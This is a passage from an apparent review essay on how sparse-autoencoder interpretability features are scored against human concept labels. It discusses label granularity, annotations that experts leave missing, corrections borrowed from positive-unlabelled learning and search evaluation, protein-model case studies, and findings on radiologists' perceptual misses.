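ΔMATCHScore = MATCHScore of the trained SAE − MATCHScore of an untrained SAE

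The correction is rough. Suppose a small SAE and a large one each have a trained feature with an F1 of 0.8 for some attribute, and the best random feature has an F1 of 0.1 in the small SAE and 0.3 in the large one. The method would choose the trained feature in both cases, so luck played no part, but the correction subtracts 0.1 from the small SAE's score and 0.3 from the large one's.

Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the quality and granularity of the annotations limit the score, and that it cannot match a feature to a concept the annotations leave out. They suspect that some unmatched features correspond to low-level or background concepts the network relies on, but they leave the question open.

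### Dictionary size and the granularity of the labels

On CUB with CLIP, the ΔMATCHScore was highest at 256 features for Matryoshka SAEs, 512 for BatchTopK and 2,048 for TopK. For JumpReLU, it was still rising at 4,096. On COCO, it generally rose with size and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 features. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, partly because of these results and partly because larger SAEs often did worse in a test with edited images.

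This preference could partly reflect how fine the labels are. Three of the designs allow about 32 features to fire on each image, a number Klotz and colleagues chose because the average CUB image has 32 attributes. An average attribute therefore applies to 32/312, or about 10%, of the images. In an SAE with L features, an average feature fires on 32/L of them. If a feature fires on a share p of the images and a label applies to a share q, the F1 can't be higher than 2 × min(p, q) / (p + q), even if the two overlap as much as possible. For average features and labels, the limits are:

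| Features in the SAE | Share of images on which an average feature fires | Highest possible F1, one feature | Highest possible F1, up to three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 25% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 12.5% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 512 | 6.3% | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 3.1% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 2,048 | 1.6% | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| 4,096 | 0.8% | 0.14 | 0.37 |

The limit for one feature is highest when the SAE has about as many features as there are attributes, and the limit for three is highest at somewhat larger sizes. This fits the peaks at 256 and 512. With 3,000 finer attributes for the same birds, much larger SAEs might have done best.

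Other results fit this explanation badly. TopK allows the same 32 features per image but peaked at 2,048. However, the firing rates in the table are averages, and if many features in a large SAE never fire, the rest must fire more often. Klotz and colleagues also fixed the size at 1,024 and varied the number of features allowed per image. One-to-one matching worked best with 16 or 32 features and got much worse above that. If firing rates were the main cause, it should have worked best with about 105, the number at which features fire as often as labels apply. The two designs that peaked early also became worse at reconstructing new bird images as they grew, which suggests that the decline on CUB may instead come from overfitting a fairly small collection.

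The granularity of the labels may contribute to the preference for moderately sized SAEs, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. A direct test would be to rescore the same SAEs after merging the attributes into coarser ones or splitting them into finer ones. If the best size changed with the labels, the preference would reflect the labels more than the SAEs.

### What the edited images rule out

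A feature may match a label just because the two tend to occur together. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that were meant to differ in one respect. They changed one attribute of a bird, for example turning a plain breast into a spotted one, or removed one kind of object from a COCO scene. After checks by a classifier and by people, 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes remained.

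For each pair, they looked at the group of features that they had matched to the changed attribute. The response is +1 if the edit switches the group on, −1 if it switches the group off, and 0 if nothing changes. The score, called TAPAScore, is:

TAPAScore = average response to added attributes − average response to removed attributes

A perfect score is 2 for the birds. It is 1 for the scenes, because those edits only remove things.

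The edits provide good evidence against some false matches. If a feature matched to "umbrella" really tracked wet streets, it would keep firing after the umbrella disappeared. The edits also revealed problems that the matching score had missed. With TopK on CLIP's bird images, the matching score kept rising up to 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Across SAEs on COCO, the group matching score was almost uncorrelated with TAPAScore, and the one-to-one matching score was negatively correlated with it.

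The edits don't rule out an effect of label granularity. Suppose a large SAE has one feature for the spotted breast of a thrush and another for the spotted breast of a woodpecker. If the generator paints spots on a gull, both features may stay inactive, which would lower the TAPAScore. Klotz and colleagues interpret the decline in large SAEs as a loss of interpretability, but the features could also have become more specific than the attributes. Label granularity can't explain everything here either, because the decline on birds was much weaker when DINOv2 was tested with the same labels, and Matryoshka SAEs did best at the largest sizes.

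The edits are also imperfect. In a blind check of 150 bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter, people rejected 10.7%. When an edit should have left an attribute unchanged, the group matched to that attribute still switched on or off 21% of the time for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but they are high enough to obscure small differences between SAEs.

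TAPAScore excludes unmatched features because the test starts with groups selected using the labels. A feature for an unlisted concept could respond perfectly to a change in that concept without affecting the score.

### How much the bird labels leave out

Concept bottleneck models first predict human concepts from an image, such as "red wing", and then use those concepts to predict the answer. On CUB, widely used models of this kind identify a bird's species correctly more than 70% of the time. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, October 2026) estimated how much the CUB attributes reveal about the species. Its classifiers received only the human labels for each photograph, covering the 112 attributes that such models normally use. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, where guessing would score 0.5%.

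Much of the models' accuracy must therefore come from information that the labels don't record. The 112 attributes are enough to distinguish the 200 species, since each species gets a different set of attributes when researchers combine the labels from all its photographs by majority vote. Labels for single photographs contain less information, because one crowd worker labelled each photograph, parts of the bird were often hidden, and a yes-or-no answer can't record how curved a beak is. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37% as a rough reference point and not as a ceiling.

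When a network could use the whole image, the species could be read from its concept scores 72% of the time. When each score was limited to a small patch of the image, this fell to 43%, close to what the human labels support. Most of the information beyond the human labels therefore came from cues spread over a wider area. Even with small patches, after training on the majority-vote labels, scores for the body, wings and tail tended to be highest on patches of the head, probably because the head is a good clue to the species. A feature can therefore match the label "brown wing" quite well while responding to the head of a bird that usually has brown wings.

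None of this shows that the networks use concepts unfamiliar to people. Any birdwatcher knows what a cardinal is, but "cardinal" is not one of the attributes. A perfect cardinal feature would fire on about 0.5% of the photographs, since cardinals are one of 200 species. For an attribute that cardinals share with 19 other species, the feature would have a precision of 1 but a recall of about 0.05, so its F1 would be below 0.10. In the largest SAEs that Klotz and colleagues trained, an average feature fires on 0.8% of the photographs. Some of those features may track species, which would be easy to check because CUB also has species labels.

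### Defining interpretability as a match with human concepts

Someone could reply that none of this is a flaw, because interpretability means matching human concepts, as both Bau and colleagues and Klotz and colleagues define it. By that definition, an SAE full of unfamiliar features is less interpretable, even if it describes the network perfectly.

But the scores only measure how well units match a particular list of labels. The freely written names in Bau and colleagues' experiment show that a unit can be interpretable by any ordinary standard and still have no suitable label on the list.

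The definition also limits what a researcher can conclude from a score. A tool with a high score may still have missed most of what the network uses, and the unmatched features of a low-scoring tool may not be noise. An SAE that scores lower than another may have found fewer of the listed concepts or divided them differently, but it may still describe the network better. Saralajew and colleagues say that concept vocabularies and annotation protocols define an "interpretive contract" for a model. A tool can find every concept in such a contract and still miss features that the contract doesn't cover.

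Missing labels matter most when people use interpretability tools to look for unwanted behaviour. Klotz and colleagues suggest that their method could help identify spurious representations that might otherwise go undetected, which it could do if the spurious cue were in the label set. But if a bird classifier relied on a photographer's watermark and nobody had labelled watermarks, the watermark feature would be one of hundreds of unmatched features.

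### Choosing tools by their matching scores

Researchers use these scores to choose a type of SAE, its size and the number of features that can fire at once. Choosing this way favours human-legible features, even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a team is limited to 100 features and compares two settings. One finds 60 listed concepts and 40 real but unlisted ones, and the other finds 70 listed concepts and 30 duplicates of them. The second setting scores higher on the per-concept average and, if the duplicates also match, on the share of matched features, but it describes less of what the network does. A team can also raise the matched share of tool A from 60% to 100% by deleting its 40 unmatched features.

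If a field selects several generations of tools by how well they match expert labels, it may end up with tools that are very good at finding what people already expected. Their output would then make networks look more human than they are, because the selection would have removed much of the evidence to the contrary.

Labels are still useful when some features have no name in the label set. Karvonen and colleagues found that chess SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equally good on the usual measures that need no labels. Only the scores based on labeled board positions showed that the larger SAEs were better.

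Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that tests built around known concepts have already given SAEs an undeservedly bad reputation. One large evaluation used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player. Classifiers using SAE features did no better than classifiers using the language model's internal activity directly. In another evaluation, which used 500 concepts, several simple methods beat the SAE. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then announced that it would lower the priority of SAE research.

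In both evaluations, the researchers chose the concepts beforehand. Peng and colleagues think that SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, such as when researchers want to learn what makes people click on a headline. But they call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have specified it in advance, even if people already have that concept. The features in their examples track familiar things like protests, climate change and cats. These examples show that tests of known concepts can miss a real use of SAEs, but they are not evidence that SAEs find concepts people lack.

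## Missing labels counted as errors

Even when a concept is in the label set, annotators may leave many examples of it unmarked, as the radiologists who labeled VinDr-Mammo did with benign findings. Scoring usually treats unmarked examples as lacking the concept, so a feature gets a lower score for detecting cases the annotators left out.

### What a perfect detector scores

Suppose that a concept has N true cases, that annotators labelled a fraction c of them, and that they labelled nothing else. A perfect detector fires on all N cases and nowhere else. Only cN of its firings carry a label, so the rest look like false positives:

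measured precision = cN / N = c

measured recall = cN / cN = 1

measured F1 = 2c / (1 + c)

The perfect detector therefore gets an F1 of 0.95 if annotators marked 90% of the cases, 0.67 if they marked half and 0.40 if they marked a quarter.

Now suppose that 100 examples contain the concept and people marked only the 10 most conspicuous. Three features that never fire on an example without the concept would get these scores:

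| The feature fires on | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured F1 | True F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 cases | 0.10 | 1 | 0.18 | 1 |
| The 10 conspicuous cases | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| The 90 other cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

The perfect feature and the one that finds only the obvious cases have swapped scores. The feature that finds the 90 cases people missed looks worthless, though it may be the most useful of the three to someone who already has the labels.

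Missing labels can also affect the threshold researchers choose for counting a feature as firing. They often try several thresholds and keep the one with the highest F1. If a feature is strongly active on the 10 conspicuous cases and weakly active on the other 90, a high threshold raises its measured F1 from 0.18 to 1 while cutting its true recall from 1 to 0.10. The researchers would then report a narrower feature than the one the network has.

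### Correcting for labels missing at random

Learning from some labelled positive cases and a mass of unlabelled ones is known in machine learning as positive-unlabelled learning. There is a simple correction if every true case had the same chance c of getting a label. A share c of the feature's correct firings then carries a label, so:

measured precision = c × true precision

true precision = measured precision / c

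Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples contain the concept and annotators marked a random 10 of them. A feature fires on 125 examples, 80 of which contain the concept. On average 8 of those 80 are labelled, so the measured precision is 8/125, or 0.064. Dividing by 0.1, the fraction of true cases that were labelled, gives the true precision, 0.64. Recall needs no correction, because the 10 labelled cases are a random sample of the 100 and the feature finds about 8 of them. The correction raises the F1 from 0.12 to 0.71.

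Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive an equivalent formula from α, the share of all examples that really contain the concept:

true precision = α × recall / (share of all examples on which the feature fires)

In the example, this is 0.1 × 0.8 / 0.125, which is again 0.64. They also correct the AUC when unlabelled examples have stood in for negative ones:

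true AUC = (measured AUC − α/2) / (1 − α)

If a fifth of the unlabelled examples are really positive, a measured AUC of 0.80 corresponds to a true AUC of 0.875. If some of the labels are false, correcting the AUC also requires knowing what share of them are false.

Without the correction, researchers can still tell which of two features has higher precision, because random gaps multiply both features' precision by the same factor c, but they can rank the features wrongly by F1. Suppose feature A has a true precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5, and feature B has a true precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9. With complete labels, B has the higher F1, at 0.72 to A's 0.64. If only a random tenth of the cases have labels, A has the higher F1, at 0.15 to B's 0.11. Measured precision is now so low for both features that it largely determines their F1, and A's precision is higher.

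### When people miss the inconspicuous cases

Jain and colleagues tested their correction on 12 data sets with known labels, from which they drew the labelled positives at random. The labels were therefore missing at random by design. Annotators are more likely to miss cases that are hard to notice, and then c differs from feature to feature:

true precision = measured precision / c_f

Here c_f is the labelled share of the true cases on which feature f fires. In the table above, it is 0.10 for the perfect feature and 1 for the feature that fires on the conspicuous cases. Dividing the measured precision by the overall c of 0.10 gives the right precision for the perfect feature, but a precision of 10 for the other.

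An impossible result like this is at least a sign that something is wrong, but often there would be no such sign. Suppose a feature fires on the 10 conspicuous cases and on 190 examples without the concept. Its measured precision is 0.05, which is also its true precision, but the correction raises it to a plausible 0.50. The feature that finds only the 90 missed cases still has a corrected precision of zero, whatever c is. Its measured recall is also wrong, and the correction doesn't change recall.

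Even the overall c is hard to know, since it depends on the number of true cases, which the labels were supposed to provide. If labels were missing at random, no feature's measured precision could exceed c except by chance, so the highest precision among the features would give a minimum for c. But in the table the feature for conspicuous cases has a precision of 1, so a researcher using this method would wrongly conclude that the labels were complete.

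A better method is to have experts search a random sample of examples thoroughly and count what the original annotators missed. This would catch cases that annotators skipped to save time or because of a rule like the one for benign findings. It takes a lot of work for rare concepts. If one example in 1,000 contains the concept, experts must check about 50,000 examples to find 50 cases. The method also can't count cases that the experts still don't see. Suppose there are 100 true cases, the annotators marked 10, and the thorough search would find those 10 plus 20 more. The estimate of c would be 0.33 instead of 0.10, and the perfect feature's corrected precision would be only 0.30.

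### InterPLM and the Swiss-Prot labels

Biology has real examples of missing labels, because one database sometimes records what another left out. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on all six layers of one such small model, ESM-2-8M. Each SAE expanded a layer's 320 neurons into 10,240 features.

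Simon and Zou compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a database in which expert curators record what biologists know about each protein. They tested 433 concepts on 50,000 proteins, including binding sites, short sequence motifs and domains, which are longer sections of a protein with a recognisable structure or function. For each feature and concept, they tried five firing thresholds and kept the one with the highest F1. They counted a match only if the F1 was above 0.5 on each half of the proteins. They also used the labels to choose the best SAE for each layer.

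The best layer had 2,548 matching features, while no layer had more than 46 matching neurons. The features covered 143 concepts, and the neurons covered 15. SAEs trained on a copy of the model with shuffled weights had no features that matched these biological concepts, although hundreds of their features tracked individual types of amino acid. The review *From conservation scores to language models* gives a count of 2,309 features for the version of the study published in *Nature Methods* in 2025, and the same figures of 46 neurons and 143 concepts.

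Across the layers, fewer than 20% of the features matched a Swiss-Prot concept. Missing labels probably explain only part of this. By the formula above, a perfect feature would fall below the F1 threshold of 0.5 only if Swiss-Prot lacked at least two thirds of the true cases. A good but imperfect feature, with a true precision of 0.7 and a recall of 0.6, would fall below it if just 40% of the labels were missing at random. We can't tell how many features this affects without an estimate of c for each concept.

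Simon and Zou also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describe a sample of 1,200 features and use the descriptions to predict how strongly each feature would respond to new proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.72. The accuracy of a feature's description was barely correlated (0.11) with how well the feature matched Swiss-Prot. A poor match with the database was therefore weak evidence that a feature was meaningless.

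**Counting recall by domain.** Feature 7653 fires on two amino acids in the domain of tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It fired in all 45 of these domains in the test set and had no false positives. But the domains are hundreds of amino acids long and Swiss-Prot labels their whole length, so the feature's recall was 0.011 and its F1 would have been about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted recall by domain, treating a domain as found if a feature fired anywhere inside it, which raised this feature's recall to 1.0. They still counted precision by amino acid.

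The change corrects for labels that are coarser than the features but not for missing labels, because a feature's precision still falls every time it fires in an unlabelled domain.

Some apparent false positives were missing labels. Feature 939 fires on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins on which it was highly active had the Swiss-Prot label for this motif. The remaining protein's sequence around the firing closely resembled the labelled motifs, and its entry in InterPro, a resource that combines several protein databases, mentions a Nudix motif. Similarly, feature 436 fired on a protein without a Swiss-Prot label for the peptidase S1 domain, which is typical of certain protein-cutting enzymes, but InterPro lists such a domain for that protein.

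In both cases, InterPro confirms only that the motif or domain is somewhere in the protein, but the resemblance to labelled examples makes it likely that the feature fired in the right place. A third example, feature 9046, is more tentative. It fires near the sites where some bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Simon and Zou used the labelled sites in one protein to suggest where the sites might be in others, but they say these suggestions still need validation.

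They conclude that apparent false positives "often" indicate missing annotations. The examples are a few selected cases, so they show that this happens but not how often. Estimating the rate would require checking a random sample of false positives from many features.

### Whether label scores are lower bounds

*RumiFold* (Lu, Bau and Jin, 2026), a more recent protein study, states the problem openly. Lu, Bau and Jin trained a general-purpose language model to predict proteins' three-dimensional structure and answer questions about their function. They then trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the internal representation of the protein that the model uses to answer. They compared the features with Swiss-Prot labels on 100,000 proteins, using 562 concepts for single amino acids and 8,714 for whole proteins. A feature received a label only if it predicted the concept on new proteins better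 than an untrained dictionary of the same size did. In the final model, 13.7% of features passed, compared with 1.1% for the untrained dictionary.

Lu and colleagues call their label scores lower bounds because a missing Swiss-Prot annotation counts as a negative. This is correct for precision as long as no label is false, since missing labels can only make correct firings look like errors. But measured recall can be too high or too low. Among the 100 examples, the feature for conspicuous cases had a measured recall of 1 and a true recall of 0.10. Its measured F1 of 1 was also far above the true value, so an F1 score is a reliable lower bound only if labels are missing at random.

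High F1 scores are easier to interpret than middling ones. One feature fires on histidines, a type of amino acid, that bind the molecule ubiquinone, and its F1 is 0.96. Since recall cannot exceed 1, its precision must be at least 0.92, so at most 8% of its firings lack a label. The feature for the cysteines that hold iron–sulphur clusters has an F1 of 0.64, so its precision could be as low as 0.47. This lower score could mean that the feature makes many mistakes, that Swiss-Prot lacks labels for many of these sites, or some of both.

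Lower bounds are also hard to compare, because they may fall short of the truth by different amounts. In the protein data that Lu and colleagues fed into their model, 21.3% of SAE features received a label, compared with 13.7% in the model's own record. This difference does not establish that the input has more meaningful features. The model's record had dedicated features for more kinds of active site, 19 of 69 compared with 7 for the input data.

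Researchers can avoid missing labels by calculating them where possible, as Karvonen and colleagues did with board positions. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) used predicted protein structures to calculate local shape, such as how sharply the chain bends and twists around each amino acid. In the three layers they report, these measurements had a statistically significant association with 84% to 94% of SAE features. InterPro labels, which describe sections of a protein, had such an association with only 42% to 68%.

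The difference doesn't measure how many labels InterPro lacks. Setlur and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each feature on 44 measurements, which is far more flexible than looking for one matching label. They also warn that a statistically significant association can be a weak predictor of where a feature fires. A typical feature fires on about 1% of amino acids, so even a small improvement over guessing can be significant.

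### Unjudged documents in search evaluation

Researchers who compare search systems have dealt with missing labels for decades. They use a fixed collection of documents, a set of topics, and human judgements of which documents are relevant to each topic. People can't judge every document in a large collection, so the organisers pool the documents that several systems ranked highest, have people judge the pool, and count everything else as irrelevant. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues explain in *Bias and the Limits of Pooling for Large Collections* that the aim is to find enough relevant documents that treating the rest as irrelevant is acceptable.

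In 1998, Zobel examined the results of TREC, a large series of such comparisons. The systems' relative performance appeared reliable, but people had probably missed many relevant documents, so the measured recall was too high. The recall of the feature for conspicuous cases is also inflated, because nobody counted the cases it missed. Zobel proposed a new way of pooling that finds more relevant documents for the same effort.

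Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete Information*, found that the usual measures were not robust when many judgements were missing. They introduced a measure, now called bpref, that skips unjudged documents. It depends on how often a system ranks documents that people judged irrelevant above ones they judged relevant. They report that bpref agrees closely with the older measures when judgements are complete and is more robust when they are not.

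To use this idea, annotators of interpretability data would have to record "absent" as well as "present", and leave an example blank if they had not checked it. Suppose they had marked the 10 conspicuous cases as present, correctly marked 200 other examples as absent, and left the remaining 90 cases blank. On the checked examples alone, the perfect feature and the feature that finds only the conspicuous cases would both have a precision and recall of 1. Skipping the blanks removes the penalty for finding missed cases, but the scores don't show which feature finds more of them. If annotators looked at the 90 cases and wrongly marked them "absent", the perfect feature would be penalized again.

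Search researchers also reply that absolute scores matter little. NIST, the American standards institute that runs TREC, says in its slides that test collections are for comparing systems and that their scores are only relative. Some comparisons of SAEs can rely on this argument. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025) applied Simon and Zou's scoring method to two sizes of the ESM-2 model. SAEs on the larger model matched 233 of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts, and SAEs on the smaller one matched 72 or 95, depending on the design. The same labels were missing for both models, and it is hard to see how those gaps could produce such a large difference.

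Smaller differences are less reliable. The relative results in TREC held up, but many different systems had contributed the judged documents. Expert labels are like a pool with one contributor, the experts, so they favour any tool that detects what experts notice. Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues (2007), in *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation*, studied judgements that were biased against some systems and automatically built a less biased set from them. Their method led to more accurate evaluations than alternatives such as bpref, especially when people had judged many documents but the judgements were highly biased. It might also help with expert labels, but any method that extends existing labels to new cases will struggle to recognise cases unlike all the labelled ones.

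Evaluators could borrow from search more directly by pooling the firings of several interpretability tools and having experts judge them, which would show the experts cases they had not picked out themselves. As in search, a tool that did not contribute to the pool would be at a disadvantage, and cases that no tool found would remain unknown.

### Protein functions that biologists discover later

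Missing labels are unavoidable in the study of protein function. Jain and colleagues explain that a laboratory experiment that detects an activity is usually conclusive, but one that detects nothing may have failed for reasons other than the activity's absence. For most functions of most proteins, a blank database entry therefore means only that nobody has demonstrated the function.

One solution is to wait for new labels. In the CAFA challenges, which compare methods for predicting protein function, researchers make predictions for proteins whose functions are not yet recorded, then score those predictions against annotations added later. The new annotations come from experiments that were not designed to support any particular method.

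A missing label can be filled in later, as happened with the human protein TMEM68. Biologists knew which family it belonged to, but not what it did until 2023, when experiments showed that it makes a type of fat and stops doing so if a single histidine, His130, is mutated. Before then, no label would have supported a tool that identified His130 as the active site. Lu and colleagues kept TMEM68 and its close relatives out of RumiFold's training on function and active sites, though the final fine-tuning data included a cow version with only general labels. When RumiFold predicted the protein's function, 11% of its attention went to His130, more than to any other of the protein's 324 amino acids. Erasing His130 from the model's record lowered its predicted probability of catalytic activity from 0.85 to 0.65.

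Lu and colleagues don't call this a discovery, because a biologist could have guessed the site from related enzymes. They also chose this protein as an example. Across 369 other enzymes, attention separated known active sites from the rest of the protein only about as well as a simple measure of how deeply each amino acid is buried.

The same procedure would work for SAE features. Researchers could save a list of a feature's unlabelled firings, wait several years, and count how many had gained the label. They would need to compare this with similar unlabelled cases where the feature had not fired. If 5% of the firings gained the label and only 0.5% of the other cases did, the feature had probably detected cases that the original labels missed. The other 95% of firings would remain undecided, because biologists may not have studied them. This test would never confirm a feature that tracks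 something nobody investigates.

### Checking false positives fairly

Some apparent false positives are real errors by the tool. A researcher could blame any bad score on missing labels, so that explanation needs to be checked in the same way for each tool.

Suppose tools A and B each fire on 100 examples. For A, 50 of these examples have a label, and 15 of the other 50 are correct but unlabelled. For B, 60 have a label, and 20 of the other 40 are correct but unlabelled. The true precision is 0.65 for A and 0.80 for B. If A's developers re-examine only their own tool's apparent errors, they will find the 15 missing labels and report 0.65 for A against 0.60 for B. A will then look more precise than B, even though every correction was right. If they also add the 15 cases to the label set, B's recall will fall unless it finds enough of them too.

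A fair check would combine the unlabelled firings of both tools with random unlabelled examples on which neither tool fired. Experts would judge them all without knowing which were which. The random examples are needed because people may see a concept too readily once someone suggests it. If experts accept 30% of a tool's unlabelled firings but also 25% of the random examples, there is little evidence that the tool finds missing labels. Including some labelled examples would also show how often the original labels were wrong.

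This procedure can settle only cases that experts can judge. RumiFold predicted that a mouse protein called DORIP1 could cut other proteins. The prediction depended mainly on one amino acid, Cys57, and less on another, His265, which is far from Cys57 in the chain but close to it in the predicted structure. But a separate classifier built on the same model gave this function a low score. Experts could say whether the prediction is plausible, but only a laboratory experiment could determine whether DORIP1 cuts proteins, and Lu and colleagues report no such experiment.

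## What experts notice and what they can put into words

An expert may leave something unlabelled because they did not see it, because they saw it and thought it unimportant, or because they relied on it without being able to say so. How to fill the gap depends on the reason. A second look may find a nodule that a radiologist overlooked, but it will probably not help if the radiologist saw the nodule and took it for a blood vessel. If radiologists rely on something that none of them can describe, nobody can add it to the label set until someone works out what it is.

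### Looking without seeing

In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe published an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched five chest CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. Each scan was a stack of images that the radiologists scrolled through. In the last scan, the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, across five images. Twenty of the 24 radiologists failed to notice it. They spent an average of nearly six seconds on those five images, and their eyes rested on the gorilla for about a third of a second, according to Wu and Wolfe's *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (2019).

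Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, in which people concentrating on one thing miss another that is fully visible but unexpected. Wu and Wolfe concede that a gorilla is a poor model for what radiologists usually miss, because gorillas are not found in lungs. In this one respect, it is a better model for an unfamiliar concept, which nobody expects either. But people may not recognise an unfamiliar concept when someone points it out, as they would a gorilla.

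Radiologists miss real findings in similar experiments. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding et al., 2024) describes one in which 50 radiologists searched seven chest scans for nodules. The last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Of the 50 radiologists, 33 did not report the mass and 15 did not report the lymph nodes. The paper notes that this is not a clean test of inattentional blindness, because a radiologist who noticed one of the two problems might then have started looking for others. This matters little when the reports are used as labels, because an unreported finding has no label, whatever the reason it went unreported.

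Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine, who pioneered eye tracking in radiology, sorted missed nodules by how long radiologists had looked at them. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, the radiologists never looked at about 30% of the missed nodules. They looked at another 25% for less than 600 milliseconds, which Kundel and Nodine took to mean that the radiologists had not recognised anything. They looked at the remaining 45% for longer, which suggested that they had noticed something and wrongly decided not to report it.

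How long someone looks at a spot is only weak evidence of what they thought about it. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, object that a single cut-off for looking time will misclassify some errors, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. Carmody, Nodine and Kundel (1981), in *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning*, provide better evidence. They copied artificial nodules onto normal chest X-rays and tracked the eyes of four radiologists who searched them. They counted how often a radiologist looked at a nodule, looked at a distant part of the image, and then returned to the nodule. This happened with 19% of the nodules that the radiologists reported with high confidence, 83% of those they reported with low confidence, and 86% of those they looked at but did not report.

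Carmody and colleagues infer that the radiologists were comparing the suspicious spot with normal structures, such as rib ends and blood vessels, before rejecting it. The experiment used only six nodule images, but chance is unlikely to explain the result. On X-rays without nodules, the radiologists returned to a spot in this way about 0.6 times per image, counting returns anywhere in the picture.

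Most label sets leave a spot blank whether the annotator compared it with its surroundings and rejected it or never looked at it, so a blank doesn't show whether the annotator made a judgement.

### When one finding hides another

People are more likely to miss one abnormality when they have found another in the same image. In the 1990s, Kevin Berbaum and colleagues developed the standard way to measure this. They took an X-ray with a real abnormality and added a simulated nodule to a copy. If radiologists detected the real abnormality less well in the copy, the nodule must have been responsible, because nothing else had changed. According to Adamo and colleagues, such misses account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error.

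Radiologists originally called this "satisfaction of search" because they thought people stop looking once they have found something. Stopping early explains only part of the effect. In Berbaum's first test, radiologists spent as long on images with two abnormalities as on images with one. In a later chest X-ray study, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. But in a laboratory study, people who searched for less time after finding the first target were more likely to miss the second.

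Memory may also play a part. In experiments, volunteers searching for the letter T among shapes like an L missed fewer second targets if the first one disappeared once they had found it. Adamo and colleagues suggest that a found target that stays visible takes up some of the searcher's working memory.

The estimated size of the effect depends on how researchers calculate it. People usually find the easier of two targets first, so the second targets are harder than average, and comparing them with single targets exaggerates the loss. In one dataset, this comparison gave a difference of 1.63 standard deviations. A method that avoids this bias gave 0.95, which is still large.

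When annotators overlook a finding, a tool that detects it correctly gets a lower score. Suppose annotators mark small calcifications in 80% of the mammograms where these are the only finding, but in 50% of those that also contain an obvious mass. A feature that detects calcifications perfectly would have a measured precision of 0.8 on the first group and 0.5 on the second. A researcher could easily conclude that masses make the feature less accurate, when in fact they distracted the annotators. Having annotators go through the images once for each concept would probably reduce the problem, but it would take much longer.

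Distraction may also have contributed to a surprising number of disagreements about fat cells, which every pathologist can recognise. Bauer, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *A multicenter study to evaluate the analytical precision by pathologists*, tested a slide scanner made by Leica, which funded the study. Three pathologists each recorded which of 23 features they saw in 202 small areas of scanned tissue. They did this three times, at least two weeks apart, with the images in different orientations. Overall agreement between the pathologists was 91.7%. Of the 94 disagreements, 15 were about fat cells, as many as for the irregular nuclei of cancer cells and more than for any other feature. Fat cells also accounted for 15 of the 81 cases in which a pathologist disagreed with their own earlier reading.

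The result does not mean that pathologists are bad at seeing fat. In the two other parts of the study, each with a different single pathologist, fat cells were not among the features most often missed. All the examples of fat came from three slides, so one ambiguous cell could account for many of the disagreements. Bauer and colleagues show a likely cause, a cell that could pass for an empty bubble or a flaw in the slide. It is near a granuloma (a cluster of inflammatory cells) that may have drawn the pathologists' attention.

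### Seen but not worth a label

Part of becoming an expert is learning what to ignore. Wu and Wolfe cite a study in which radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue in CT scans on average, but that 26% contained 75% of the nodules. They compare this to looking for a pepper grinder in your own kitchen, where you sensibly don't check the floor. Searching this way is efficient, but if a network has learned something from the other 74% of the lung, radiologists will seldom label it.

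Experts' purposes also affect how they group what they notice. In 1997, Douglas Medin and colleagues asked taxonomists, landscapers and park maintenance workers to sort trees into groups. The taxonomists and maintenance workers both sorted by biological characteristics, though they gave different weight to different parts of the tree. The landscapers sorted largely by what the trees were useful for. A model feature that tracked a botanical family might therefore match the taxonomists' groups but not the landscapers', though both are experts on trees.

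The landscapers still knew the botanical categories, though. When the researchers asked them which trees would share a new property, they no longer relied on the groups they had made when sorting. Their sorting showed only the part of their knowledge that they found useful for one purpose.

Expertise can also change which members of a category seem typical. In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate 48 kinds of tree by how good an example of a tree each was. Novices gave high ratings to familiar trees, while experts preferred very tall trees and gave low ratings to weedy ones. Neither group preferred the average tree, the one most similar to the others. If annotators mark only the good examples of a concept, experts and novices will leave different examples unmarked.

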